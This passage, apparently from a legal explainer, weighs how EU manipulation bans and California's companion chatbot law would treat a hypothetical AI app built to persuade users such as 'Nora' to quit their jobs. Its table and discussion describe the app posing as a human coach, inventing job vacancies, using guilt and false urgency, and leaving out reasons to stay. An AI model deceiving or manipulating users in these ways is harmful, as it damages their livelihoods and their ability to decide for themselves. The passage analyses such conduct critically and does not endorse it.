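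These policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite them, as OpenAI did. They affect app makers mainly through contracts, because an AI company can cut off a customer who breaks its usage rules. An app maker that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers is much harder to stop.

### An app that advertises quitting

No rule discussed here forbids a company in itself from selling an app with the slogan "We talk people into quitting their jobs." The European Commission treats persuasion as lawful if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh that information. The slogan helps meet the first condition. It also doesn't prove a violation, because the EU bans techniques that impair informed decisions, and the company has admitted only that it wants to change people's decisions.

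But the slogan helps only with users who have seen it. If the app store lists the product as "career advice", many users won't know that it argues for one side.

| What the app does | EU | California, for adults |
|---|---|---|
| States its aim and gives accurate reasons to quit | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pretends to be a human career coach | Forbidden | Forbidden if it counts as a companion chatbot and would fool a reasonable person |
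| Invents job vacancies | Forbidden if significant harm is likely | Probably forbidden as a deceptive practice |
| Uses guilt and false urgency on people who hesitate | Forbidden if it impairs their decision and significant harm is likely | No specific rule |
| Leaves out good reasons to stay | Unclear | Unclear |

California's companion chatbot law probably covers an app that talks to Nora every day for a month and asks how she is feeling, but probably not one that tries to persuade her in a single conversation. Either way, she could sue under that law only for something like a missing notice, not for having been persuaded.

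In the EU, the hardest question is whether losing a salary is significant harm. Suppose 90 out of 100 users who resign find a better job within two months, and the other ten are unemployed for a year. The company would say the average user benefits. A regulator could answer that serious harm to one in ten was reasonably likely, and that the company should have foreseen it. The Commission doesn't specify what percentage of users would have to be harmed, but it says the bans should be interpreted narrowly, which favours the company. The regulator's case would be stronger if the app targeted people who were deep in debt.

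Leaving out the reasons to stay is also risky. The Commission thinks people need to know the risks and benefits of each option to make an informed decision, and it notes that even accurate information can mislead. An app that knows about Nora's bonus but never mentions it could therefore face legal trouble, even though its slogan is honest.

The advertising must also be accurate. A true figure for how many users resign could still mislead customers if it included people who would have resigned anyway. Under the same rule, a laboratory may advertise that its model beat champion debaters in typed conversations, if it did, but the claim that the model "can persuade anyone" would be false.

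If the company avoids these mistakes, it can probably sell the app to adults without first finding out whether the people who quit are better off. A university that wanted to test the same app on volunteers would usually have to ask an ethics board.
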